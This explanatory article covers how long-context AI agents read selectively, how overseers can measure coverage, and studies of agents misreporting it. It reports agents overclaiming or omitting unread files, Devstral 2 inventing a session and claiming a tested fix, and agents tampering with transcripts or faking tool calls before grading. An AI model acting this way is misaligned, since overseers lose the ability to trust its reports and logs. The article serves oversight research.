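# Auditing what a long-context AI agent chose not to read

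## How an agent searches an input it cannot read whole

A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, repeatedly calling a tool, such as a search command or a program that opens files, and reading what it returns. People now give agents inputs far larger than any model can take in at once, such as a company's archive of accident records or several years of server logs. The agent searches the input and reads selected parts, so most of the text may never reach the model. The agent's overseer, who may be a person or another automated system, must then decide, as accountants and lawyers do in their own work, how far to trust a statement about a whole collection when it is based on only part of it.

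Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares the windows of recent models with the lengths of famous books. GPT 5.6 Sol, at 1.05 million tokens, can hold *War and Peace* and a good deal more, while Claude Opus 4.5, at 200,000, could not hold the New Testament. The window must also hold the model's instructions, the question, the model's earlier output and its tools' results.

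A tool call is text in a fixed format, often a single line of code, that the model writes and the surrounding software (the harness) carries out. The harness then puts the result into the model's context window. As Belcak and colleagues point out, a search command can scan every file on a disk, but only the excerpts it returns enter the model's context.

### The input as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026) turned this way of working into a general method in *Recursive Language Models*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised. Their method keeps the input out of the context window and puts it into a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), a programming session in which one enters some code, the computer runs it and prints the result, and one enters some more.

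1. The harness opens a session and stores the whole input in it as a variable, that is, under a name by which code can refer to it. It also adds a function that sends any piece of text to a further model call, or sub-call.
2. The model receives a description of the variable: its length, a short prefix, and how to get at the rest.
3. The model writes code, which may print a passage, look for a phrase, cut the text into pieces or hand pieces to sub-calls. The harness runs the code on the full input.
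4. The harness adds the code to the model's history, together with a short prefix of whatever the code printed and the length of the whole printout.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable named Final. The harness returns its content as the answer.

The blog post *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* describes the design as two pools of text, one in the programming session and one in the model's context window. Every print command moves some text from the first pool to the second. The model writes the code, so it controls what moves.

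The trimming in step 4 stops the window from filling up too soon. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c, the main model gets at most K/c turns. GPT-5, one of the models in the experiments, had a window of 272,000 tokens, so at an illustrative 2,000 tokens a turn it would get 136 turns. Over a whole run, the main model can read at most one window's worth of text, or about 3% of an 8-million-token input. Anything beyond that has to go through sub-calls, whose results come back to the main model in condensed form, if at all.

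Many agents work similarly without the special session. Belcak and colleagues put long inputs into files and let the agent run standard commands on them, such as grep, which prints the lines that match a pattern.

### Patterns, samples, chunks and cut-off output

Pattern search is the usual starting point. A regular expression, or regex, is a template for matching text. For example, the regex `injur(y|ies|ed)` matches "injury", "injuries" and "injured". In one run that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 had a thousand documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and a riddle asking who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The model searched for nine words and phrases. Some came from the question ("festival", "beauty pageant"), and others, such as "bagoong" and "La Union", came from the model's background knowledge of such stews and where people eat them. Its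 code printed at most five matches for each, with 400 characters of text on either side, so this first search returned no more than 45 excerpts, or roughly 9,000 tokens, about 0.1% of the input. One excerpt looked promising, so the model passed it to a sub-call, confirmed the result with two more, and gave the right name. The whole run cost $0.079.

The model set the limit of five matches itself, although Zhang and colleagues had instructed it to "explicitly look through the entire context" before answering. With that limit, a search for a common word like "festival" would have stopped long before the last document. Belcak and colleagues gave their agents the opposite instruction, to "read only what you need". An overseer cannot infer from the instructions alone how much an agent read.

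Sampling means reading some items and using them to draw conclusions about the rest. One test question asks whether, in a list of 3,182 trivia questions, those that call for a description are more or less common than those that call for a number. It includes the instruction "Do not try to guess, estimate, or approximate the result." But Qwen3-Coder, the other large model in the experiments, wrote a loop that stopped after the first 1,000 questions, counted the types among those, and answered for the whole list. The answer happened to be correct, but the count left out more than two thirds of the questions, and the one-line answer did not show this. The first 1,000 were also not a random sample, so they were a fair guide to the rest only if the order of the list was unrelated to the type of question.

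Chunking means cutting the input into pieces and sending them to separate model calls. In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to search a file of 794 lines and list every pair of users who had both asked certain kinds of question. It cut the lines into batches of 100, had a sub-call label each batch, and used ordinary code to find the pairs. Chunking is the most thorough of these methods because it can reach every line, and it becomes selective only when the agent sends only some of the chunks to sub-calls. Thorough reading does not guarantee a good answer. In this run, the model assembled a list of pairs from the labels, redid the work five times, and then returned a different, incorrect list that it had composed directly.

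Some selection happens without any decision by the model, because tools cut off long output that could otherwise fill the context window after one careless command. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose file reader shows only the beginning and end of a long file and whose directory listing stops at 500 entries. In a folder of 20,000 files, that listing would show one in forty. The reading tool in the experiments of Belcak and colleagues returns at most 8,000 characters, but it also prints the command that fetches the next stretch, indicating that more text remains. Without such a notice, the model may treat a fragment as the whole.

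### When part of the text is enough

Selective reading is often the right thing to do. The best evidence in *Recursive Language Models* comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions whose answers require facts from several documents. For each of 150 questions, Zhang and colleagues supplied a thousand documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 could not accept inputs of that size on its own. With the recursive method, it answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. They estimate that feeding the same documents to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question if it could accept that much input.

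Costs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of $1.22, which was more than the average. An agent that read all the documents cost only $0.57 per question by using the still smaller GPT-5-nano to summarise them along the way, but it answered just 70.5% correctly. On this benchmark, accuracy is therefore at least as strong a reason to read selectively as cost.

One reason to read selectively is that models get worse at using their input as it grows, an effect that developers call context rot and that sets in well before the context window is full. *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* describes an agent built on Gemini 2.5 to play Pokémon that deteriorated rapidly beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model accepts a million. Belcak and colleagues compared full and selective reading on seven benchmarks with long inputs, letting the selective agents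 condense their own history when it grew too long. With selective reading, Claude Opus 4.5's results ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 40, and GPT 5.6 Sol gained between 1 and about 31 points.

One of those seven, Counting-Stars, comes close to an exhaustive search. It scatters 32 marked numbers through a long text and asks for all of them. With selective reading, both models reached a mean score of 99.7%, but only 81.2% of the answers were exactly right. Full reading did worse, with 65.1% exactly right for Opus and 76.6% for GPT. Still, nearly one in five selective-reading answers would have failed someone who needs the complete set, and this is an easy version of the problem because the numbers carry a mark that a search can look for.

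How much an agent can safely skip depends on how much of the input bears on the answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases. In S-NIAH, a "needle in a haystack" test, the answer is one phrase or number in unrelated text, and the amount of relevant text stays the same as the input grows. Leading models already solve this reliably at a million tokens. In OOLONG, the input is a long list of trivia questions, and the model must classify each one by type and report on the totals. Nearly every line affects the answer, so the work grows in proportion to the input. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of users whose questions meet some condition. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs, and doubling the entries roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

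With GPT-5 as the main model, the scores (in percent) were these:

| Benchmark and input length | What the answer depends on | GPT-5 alone | Recursive method | Recursive method without sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | a few documents | 0 (input too long) | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | nearly every line | 44.0 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 |

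The last column matters most to an overseer. In this variant the model could still run code over the entire input, but it could not make sub-calls, which have another model read the pieces. That made little difference on BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG it lowered GPT-5's score by 20 points, to below what GPT-5 scored when it read the whole input in its window. Drawing on runs with Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues explain that without sub-calls the model sorted lines by keyword because it had no way to have each one understood. The list includes "What is a tonne?" and "What is the Orange Bowl?", and a pattern that looks for "What is" treats the two alike, even though they call for different kinds of answer. Qwen3-Coder also scored lower on OOLONG without sub-calls (43.5, compared with 48.0 with them), but still higher than the 36.0 it scored by reading everything.

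Later tests of the method gave mixed results. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares approaches using GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. The model scored 59.2 when given the full text, 64.4 with the recursive method, and 71.8 as a coding agent. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried the method on two other models with 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, it raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0, and it made both models worse at finding a single hidden item in a text. The samples are small, and DeepSeek's score of 0 is misleading because the model found the answers but did not give them in the required format. Still, the Kimi result suggests that an agent with search tools does not always do better than a model that reads the full text.

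Newer models have superseded GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what an agent would achieve today. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have adopted the method's main features, and they test the method on newer models. Their results suggest that newer models still often make do with code and excerpts. On eight hard benchmarks, Qwen3.8-27B made at least one sub-call in only 43.2% of its runs. After training on examples of how to divide up such tasks, it did so in 97.4%, and its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5.

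### Twenty thousand incident reports

In a hypothetical case, a company has 20,000 incident reports, each in its own file, and asks an agent to find every report that describes an injury. Even at 100 words each, the reports would fill GPT 5.6 Sol's context window two and a half times. The agent therefore uses a regex to search for injury-related words and lists only the names of the 1,500 files that match. It reads 1,000 of these, finds 160 that describe an injury, and submits those 160 as its answer. That leaves 19,000 reports unread, or 95% of the archive, made up of 500 that matched and 18,500 that did not. For simplicity, this example assumes that the agent correctly judges every report it reads.

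The task resembles OOLONG more than a needle test, because any of the 20,000 reports might belong on the list. The agent has nevertheless approached it as a needle test.

Three quantities from the study of search engines describe how well it did. Precision is the share of the selected items that are relevant. Among the 1,000 reports that the agent selected for reading, 160 described an injury, so the precision of its selection was 16%. (The list it submitted has a precision of 100%, given the assumption about its judgement.) Prevalence is the share of relevant items in the whole collection. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the agent found. If U stands for the number of injury reports in the unread remainder, then

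recall = 160 / (160 + U)

prevalence = (160 + U) / 20,000

The overseer can work out precision from the reports the agent read. Recall and prevalence both depend on U, which nobody knows. The overseer can be certain only that prevalence is at least 0.8%, its value if U is zero and the agent has found everything.

Recall depends heavily on U. If the 500 matching reports that the agent never opened are like the 1,000 it did open, 16% of them describe an injury. That adds 80 injury reports, and recall falls to 67%. If 1% of the other 18,500 reports also describe an injury without using any of the words in the regex ("he was taken to hospital"), that adds another 185, and recall falls to 38%. In each case, the agent would return the same 160 reports, all of them correct.

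The agent read those 1,000 reports because they contained words about injuries, and there is no reason to expect the same 16% rate among reports without such words. Applying that rate to the whole archive to estimate 3,200 injury reports would therefore be a mistake.

An overseer who receives the 160 reports therefore needs to find out three things. The first is what the agent read, including whether it read each of the 1,000 reports in full or only the lines around the match. The second is whether the reports it read are representative of the archive, or at least of the injuries in it. The third is how many injury reports it missed among the other 19,000.

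## What counts as having read something

The share of the incident archive that the agent read depends on what counts as reading. It is 100% if running a regex over a report counts, and 0.8% if only the 160 reports in the answer count.

An item can pass through six stages on its way into an answer:

| Stage | What it means for an item | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | Code processed its text | 20,000 |
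| Listed | Its name or identifier appeared in a result that the model received | 1,500 |
| Exposed | Some of its own text entered the model's context | 1,000 |
| Inspected | The agent took a deliberate step to look inside it | 1,000 |
| Still in context | Its text is in the window when the model writes the answer | up to 1,000 |
| Used | Its content affected the answer | 160 or 1,000 |

Exposure and inspection coincide here only because the agent set grep to return only file names. If grep had printed the matching lines, text from all 1,500 matching reports would have entered the model's context, but the agent would still have inspected only 1,000.

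Use is harder to define. The answer contains 160 reports, but the 840 that the agent read and rejected also shaped it, since any of them might have belonged on the list. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, offers a workable test. It counts evidence as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of its retrieval. By that test, agents often failed to use evidence they had already found. The test would not count a report that the model read and dismissed without mentioning it.

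Researchers also define inspection differently. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, count a paper as inspected once the agent has run a search inside it, even if that search returns an error. *SEEDS* (2026) counts a document only when its full text goes to a model that reads it. An agent that searched inside ten papers and got a few lines from each would have inspected ten papers by Li and Zhao's definition and none by the *SEEDS* definition.

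### Fixing the unit

Coverage is a fraction, and it has no value until someone fixes both the stage and the unit:

coverage = units of the input that reached the stage / all such units in the input

Suppose each incident report has ten lines, and the agent displayed only three lines of each report it opened. It then saw 5% of the files but only 1.5% of the lines. If it read the 1,000 reports in full, it would probably cover more than 5% of the tokens, because long reports are more likely than short ones to contain a search word.

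Coverage can be much higher when counted by file than by line. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that in 17.8% of the runs where an agent saw something from every file, it saw less than half of the lines.

Coverage also applies to a particular version of the input. If someone edits a report after the agent has opened it, the agent has not read the current version. One remedy is to store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes whenever the content does, and to mark the file as unread when its fingerprint changes.

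### Cases that test the definitions

In *Read Less, Solve More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three quantities that are easily confused. Processing scope is how much of a source a program examined. Model exposure is how much of it entered the model's context. Evidence coverage records which of the agent's current questions have supporting text and which are still open, so it is measured against those questions rather than the length of the input. An agent that wants the date and place of one accident can find both in two lines of a long report. Evidence coverage is little help with a request for every injury report, because nobody knows in advance how many exist.

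If a regex scans every byte of the archive and displays three lines, the processing scope is the whole archive and the exposure is three lines. The model also learns that no other line matches the pattern. The scan counts as reading the rest only when a pattern can decide the question. A pattern can decide which reports contain the word "ladder", but it can't reliably decide which describe an injury, because it could miss one that says "he was taken to hospital".

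Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up a column in a table and returns the total, the number of rows and the source. The model sees none of the individual entries, yet the total depends on all of them and is probably more reliable than one from a model that read every entry. Low exposure is not a defect here, so an overseer should instead check the code, especially how it handled blank cells or a figure that someone typed in hours instead of days. The agent might have to look at some rows to learn that such entries exist.

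When an agent hands part of its work to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions, an overseer can ask whether any model read a file or whether the main agent did. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent's tool results stay in its own session, and only its final message goes back to the main agent. If a sub-agent reads 100 incident reports and replies that four describe injuries, the main agent has seen none of the reports. Smyth and colleagues merge the main agent's records with the sub-agent's and count a file as read if either agent read from it. That is the right choice for finding out whether any model looked at the file, but to judge whether the main agent could have caught a sub-agent's mistake, the overseer needs separate records.

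Text can also leave the context window after the model has seen it. Li and Zhao count a paper as seen if it appeared at any point, even though their software generally condensed older full-text results into summaries. Liu and colleagues compare their method with one that keeps only the ten latest tool results. Under that rule, an agent that went through 1,000 incident reports in batches of 20 would finish with only the last 200 in its window. Losing the other 800 does no harm if the agent wrote down a verdict on each batch as it went, but it is a serious problem if the agent planned to decide at the end.

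Liu and colleagues also measure how long text stays. If |eᵢ| is the amount of new text at step i and Rᵢ is the number of later model calls that still include it, then

replay-weighted exposure = Σ |eᵢ| × Rᵢ

A batch of 20 incident reports is about 2,700 tokens. If it stays in context for ten more calls, it adds 27,000 tokens to the sum of input tokens across all calls, and if it stays for fifty, it adds 135,000. This sum is useful for estimating the burden on the model, but it is a poor measure of coverage because a small amount of text sent repeatedly can produce a large total.

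Boilerplate causes the opposite error. If every incident report opens with the same heading, an agent that displays the first line of each file will appear to have read all 20,000 but will have learned nothing about any of them. Smyth and colleagues avoid this by counting a file as read only when the model sees at least one line that occurs in no other file. Their rule is still lenient, because one line is enough.

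### Found but never opened

Li and Zhao's study shows why recording the stages separately is useful. They gave agents 540 questions, each describing one scientific paper to identify. The agent could search for papers, search inside a paper, or answer. A search inside a paper returned at most three short excerpts, so even an inspected paper was mostly unread. A run could last up to 30 rounds, with a soft limit of 110,000 tokens on the model's context.

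The collection held the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million papers and the full text of 7,703. About half of the full texts were target papers from the benchmark that supplied the questions, which may have made the targets easier to find than in ordinary use.

Li and Zhao compared five sets of instructions. In the raw condition, the agent had to use the whole question as its search query every time. In the keyword condition, it wrote short queries and could change them. The read-first condition also used keyword search but required the agent to look inside papers. In the decomposition condition, the agent split the question into parts and searched for each. In the adaptive condition, it revised its queries based on the candidates it had found. The software recorded every search result and action without marking which paper was the target, and Li and Zhao matched the records to the targets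 after the runs.

They call a target "exposed" when its identifier appears in a list of search results, which is the listed stage in the table above. The outcomes were these:

| Condition | Correct | Wrong, target neither listed nor inspected | Wrong, target listed but not inspected | Wrong, target inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 96 (17.8%) | 333 | 67 | 44 |
| Keyword | 133 (24.6%) | 64 | 277 | 66 |
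| Read-first | 133 (24.6%) | 62 | 273 | 71 |
| Decomposition | 138 (25.6%) | 67 | 277 | 58 |
| Adaptive | 122 (22.6%) | 68 | 282 | 68 |

(One read-first run crashed and left no record.)

Keyword search nearly solved the problem of finding the target paper, listing it on 476 questions, compared with 207 for raw search. But accuracy rose by only 6.9 percentage points, because most of the failures moved to a later stage. Raw search never turned up the target on 333 questions. With keyword search, the agent answered 64 of these correctly, but on 182 of them the target was listed and the agent never looked inside it.

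Many of these targets appeared near the top of the list. When the target first appeared among the top five results, the agent still failed to look inside it 47% of the time. In all 277 keyword failures where the target was listed but not inspected, the agent took at least one more valid action after the target appeared. However, 167 of these runs eventually hit a token or turn limit, which may explain some of the failures.

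Li and Zhao's counts for keyword search imply that the agent was right on 125 of the 191 questions where it inspected the target paper, and on only 8 of the 285 where the target was listed but not inspected. But an agent inspects the papers that already look promising, and the clues that lead it to open the right paper may also lead it to the right answer, so these counts don't show that agents should inspect more.

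The read-first rule was meant to make agents inspect more. If a search for papers returned any that the agent had not yet tried, it had to look inside a paper before it could search again or answer. If it tried to skip this step, the software replaced its action with a search inside the highest-ranked untried paper. Any inspection the agent chose itself also satisfied the rule.

Searches inside papers rose by 27.4%, from 7.56 to 9.63 per question, but the number of questions on which the agent inspected the target paper rose only from 191 to 199. Accuracy did not change, because the agent gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 compared with keyword search alone. Only 22 of the 1,720 forced searches (1.3%) were inside the target paper, compared with 11% of the searches the agent chose itself.

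The rule may still affect accuracy, despite the equal scores. Li and Zhao ran each condition once, so much of the exchange of 60 answers for 60 may be ordinary variation between runs, and their 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about four points in either direction. They also could not confirm that every condition used the same underlying model. The result about effort is more secure because it comes from counting what the forced searches reached. Nearly all the forced inspections missed the target, but an overseer who saw only that inspections had risen by a quarter would have had no reason to suspect this.

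### Recovering coverage from a session file

Li and Zhao built their recording into the experiment. An overseer of an ordinary agent usually has to work from the session file, in which the harness stores the conversation and the tool calls. A careful calculation of line coverage takes four steps:

1. Gather the session records of the main agent and of every sub-agent.
2. Match the text that each tool returned to files and line numbers in the input.
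3. Drop lines that occur in more than one file, and count each remaining line once, however often the agent displayed it.
4. Divide by the number of such lines in the whole input.

A shortcut is to work from the agent's commands instead of the returned text. The parser in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) sorts commands into searches and reads, and separates reads of a whole file from reads of a limited range of lines. This is quick, but commands show only what the agent requested. If the agent asks for a file of 5,000 lines and the tool cuts out the middle, the parser will count lines that the model never received. It can also miss reads when a script opens the files. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) detected reads of a particular file by searching the agent's tool calls for the file's name, and acknowledges that this would miss a read hidden in a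 script that the agent wrote and ran.

The most direct evidence of exposure is the text that the harness sends to the model with each request. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) uses this text, counting repeated passages once. The method also shows when each exposure happened. In runs where one agent reached a relevant document, by the time it did so it had already seen 69% of the irrelevant text it would see in the whole run. An overseer who also wants the processing scope must record which files each program opened, which an operating system can do.

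Such records are useful to security auditors. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* presents a free tool that turns the session files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, into a map of the code they read. The tool highlights each line the agent read and shows how many times the agent read it and which sub-task it was working on. A human auditor can quickly see which code the agent did not read, and then either direct the agent to it or read it themselves.

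Asymmetric Research tried the tool on OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login software, asking agents to look for a flaw that would let an attacker run code before logging in. It ran each model five times at each effort setting. With GPT-5.4, the median run covered about 8,300 distinct lines at medium effort, 13,500 at high and 17,700 at extra-high, and the number of files rose from about 24 to 35 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 covered much more, with medians of about 30,300 lines at medium effort and 31,800 at high, and one medium-effort run reached roughly 50,000. Across five runs, Opus touched 395 different files at medium effort and 298 at high, while GPT-5.4 touched no more than 62 at any setting.

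Newer models have replaced both, but the comparison is still useful. GPT stayed close to the code that handles connections before login, the most obvious place for such a flaw, while Opus spent much of its effort on neighbouring components. The line counts don't show which approach was better.

### Comparing what agents read with what they needed

Judging whether an agent read the right lines requires a list of those lines. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) provides one for 1,136 programming tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Experienced developers started from a known fix, traced the code it depended on, and marked what a programmer would need to see. They then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and allowed it up to five attempts at a fix. If one passed the project's tests, they accepted the selection as sufficient, and a second developer removed anything redundant.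 If none passed, more developers marked the code afresh and they agreed on a version together. The final selections contain 522,115 lines in 4,548 files.

The benchmark scores each agent's selection for recall and precision against the marked code. The selection is a list that the agent must submit with its fix, naming the code it considers essential. Four models, all running in the same simple harness on 500 of the tasks, scored as follows (in percent):

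| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Seen but left off the list | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 19.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 31.3 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 36.4 |

The ranking depends on whether recall is measured by file or by line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recall by file, and GPT-5 has the highest by line. Devstral 2 is close to GPT-5 by file but 20 points behind it by line. The fifth column gives the share of the marked code that the agent displayed at some point and then omitted from its list. This share is over 40% for Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of their low recall is probably due to discarding code they had displayed rather than failing to open it.

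*CONTEXTBENCH* also measures repetition. On average, 71% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved at each step was something it had retrieved before. Counting every line displayed, including repeats, would greatly exaggerate how much of a project it had read.

### Why the log must be out of the agent's reach

An agent's own list of what it read is a poor substitute for a log. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports that Devstral 2 sometimes wrote out an entire imagined session in a single reply. One such reply contained 107 commands, a note that the model was looking at the first 100 lines of a file, and the remark "The tests pass." The harness, which accepts only one command at a time, rejected the reply. In its next message, the model submitted its work and wrote that it had made and tested the fix. Coverage computed from the model's notes would have included 100 lines that it had never received.

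An agent may also alter a genuine log. Claude Code and Codex keep their session files in the user's home directory, and an agent that can run commands under that user's account can usually edit them unless a sandbox stops it. Smyth and colleagues describe a recent incident in which agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts tried ways to tamper with them, and some transcripts contained fake tool calls. An agent can also destroy the record of its own reading without malice, for example by deleting old files to free disk space.

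In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) suggest treating the model like an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness like the system's protected core. On this view, the harness should write the reading log, since every tool call and result already passes through it, and should store the log where the agent has no permission to write. Existing agents may not offer that separation. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose assistants, and all of them ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text.

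Official guidance agrees but is still at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record inputs, tool calls and outputs, and advises organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs and make any tampering evident. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks the public how to ensure that agents keep logs of their actions that others can verify and nobody can alter. As worded, the question leaves the logging to the agents, which is the arrangement to avoid.

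### Why more coverage is not better review

An agent cannot find a flaw in code it has never seen or tested, so a gap in coverage is much more informative than a high coverage figure. Asymmetric Research warns against ranking models by coverage, because thinking hard about a small, complicated piece of code may be worth more than skimming all of it. It adds that even repeated audits by agents give no strong evidence that software is free of bugs.

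The *CONTEXTBENCH* results partly support this. Among the four models, those that selected more of the marked lines (higher line recall) generally solved more problems, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than GPT-5 despite slightly lower line recall. *CONTEXTBENCH* also tested GPT-5 in five harnesses, and the one with the highest line recall (60.6%) came fourth in problems solved.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 16,758 agent runs to examine how attempts at coding tasks fail. With more capable models and two common harnesses, 60–69% of failures on a set of Python tasks came after the agent had reached and edited at least half of the right functions. In some runs, the agent wrote the correct fix and then overwrote it. More reading would not obviously have helped in these cases. Reading mattered more on a second set of tasks, in four programming languages. In 60% of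 GPT-5's failures there, the agent had opened fewer than half of the relevant files or seen fewer than half of the relevant functions, compared with 11% on the Python tasks. How much an overseer can infer from good coverage therefore depends on whether finding the material was the hard part of the task.

Because of context rot, putting more text in an agent's context can also harm its performance. Liu and colleagues tested SparseRead, software that gives an agent selected passages instead of whole files, with six models on five kinds of task. It cut token use by 16% to 93%, and scores stayed the same or improved in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task. But when they forced selective reading on a task that required global statistics, token use rose by 309% because the agent repeatedly went back to read more.

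An agent can test code without reading it, so low coverage in a reading log does not prove that the code went untested. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes an agent that wrote tests for a software library without opening eight files that contained relevant parts of the implementation. The tests still exercised all eight of the storage sizes that those files handle.

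Equal gains in coverage can also differ greatly in value. If the agent in the incident archive opened the 500 matching reports it had skipped, its file coverage would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and it would find about 80 more injuries at the rate it had seen so far. If it instead opened 500 random reports without a search word, coverage would rise by the same amount, but it would find only about five injuries at a rate of 1%. However, those 500 reports would be its only direct evidence about the other 18,000 without a search word.

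## Whether agents admit what they left unread

A reading log shows an overseer what the agent skipped, but many overseers never look at one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who hand work to a coding agent rarely follow each step and often rely mainly on the agent's own report to learn what it did. If the agent does not mention a gap in its reading, the developers are unlikely to learn of it.

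### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

Suppose the agent that read 1,000 of the 20,000 incident reports sends its list of 160 injuries with one sentence about how it worked. It could write any of these:

- "I reviewed all 20,000 reports." This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.
- "I searched all 20,000 reports and identified 160 injuries." This is an omission. The sentence is true, since the regex ran over every file, but the agent leaves out that it opened only one report in twenty.
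- "I read 1,000 of the 1,500 reports that matched my search, and none of the others." This is an admission.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it contains an overclaim or an omission.

An overclaim is a false statement by the agent about its own actions, so the overseer can discover it by comparing the agent's message with the log. An agent that skipped some reports but claims to have read them all has overclaimed, even if its list of injuries is complete. An agent that reads about a near miss and lists it as an injury has made a factual error about the archive rather than an overclaim, and the overseer has to read the incident report to discover it.

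An overclaim is also not necessarily a lie. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, so showing that an agent lied would take evidence of what the model believed. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, likewise asks whether a user who read only the agent's messages would get a false picture when the agent could have given a true one. Under the study's rubric, a caveat counts only if it names the specific gap, so "some injuries may be missing from this list" would not disclose that 19,000 reports went unread.

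Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims that go beyond what it can support. "These are the only injuries in the archive" is an example of the second kind, because it may be true but nothing the agent did establishes it.

### How OverclaimBench works

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test suite that measures how often agents report their coverage honestly. Every task in it is feasible, so an agent that leaves a file unread could have opened it. Most earlier experiments made the task impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for example, agents that ran into obstacles such as broken tools or missing files sometimes hid the failure or claimed to have performed operations they had not.

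The suite has five scenarios. In each one, the agent receives a folder of files to review and writes a one-page brief.

| Scenario | Material | Scored files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | code of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | configuration of a company's servers | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check | code of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
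| Sprint planning | a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |
| Proof review | mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |

The prompts are neutral and ask the agent to describe the scope of its review, so an agent that doesn't mention a gap has answered the user's question incompletely.

Context limits are a weak explanation for why the study's eight proprietary models skipped files. The largest scenario fills 76% of the smallest context window among those models, and the security audit fills only 3.5% of it. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out some effect of context limits on the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

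The planted defects include a billing system that stores full card numbers, a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off, and a nightly backup that reports success while it fails. They show what an agent can miss by leaving material unread, though planted items can also help an auditor estimate recall. Smyth and colleagues recorded in advance which lines an agent would need to identify each defect. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it did not report it after they repaired the defect or removed any necessary file.

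Each proprietary model ran in its maker's own command-line tool, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Twenty runs per model and scenario would have made 1,200 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios on security grounds, leaving 1,140.

A program computed coverage from the transcripts, counting a file as touched if any agent in the run had seen one line unique to it. If an agent had touched every file, its run needed no further judgement. For the rest, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and saved brief alongside a list of the files it had and had not touched, then classified the report as an overclaim, an omission or an admission. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each report eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs, and most disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't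 affect the combined rate of misleading reports. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't rule out the judge being consistently too harsh or too lenient.

### What the twelve models reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). They overclaimed in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Their reviews were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

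The rates below are percentages. The last three columns cover only the incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with a file untouched | Overclaim | Omission | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4 | 39.7 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34.1 | 56.1 | 90.2 |
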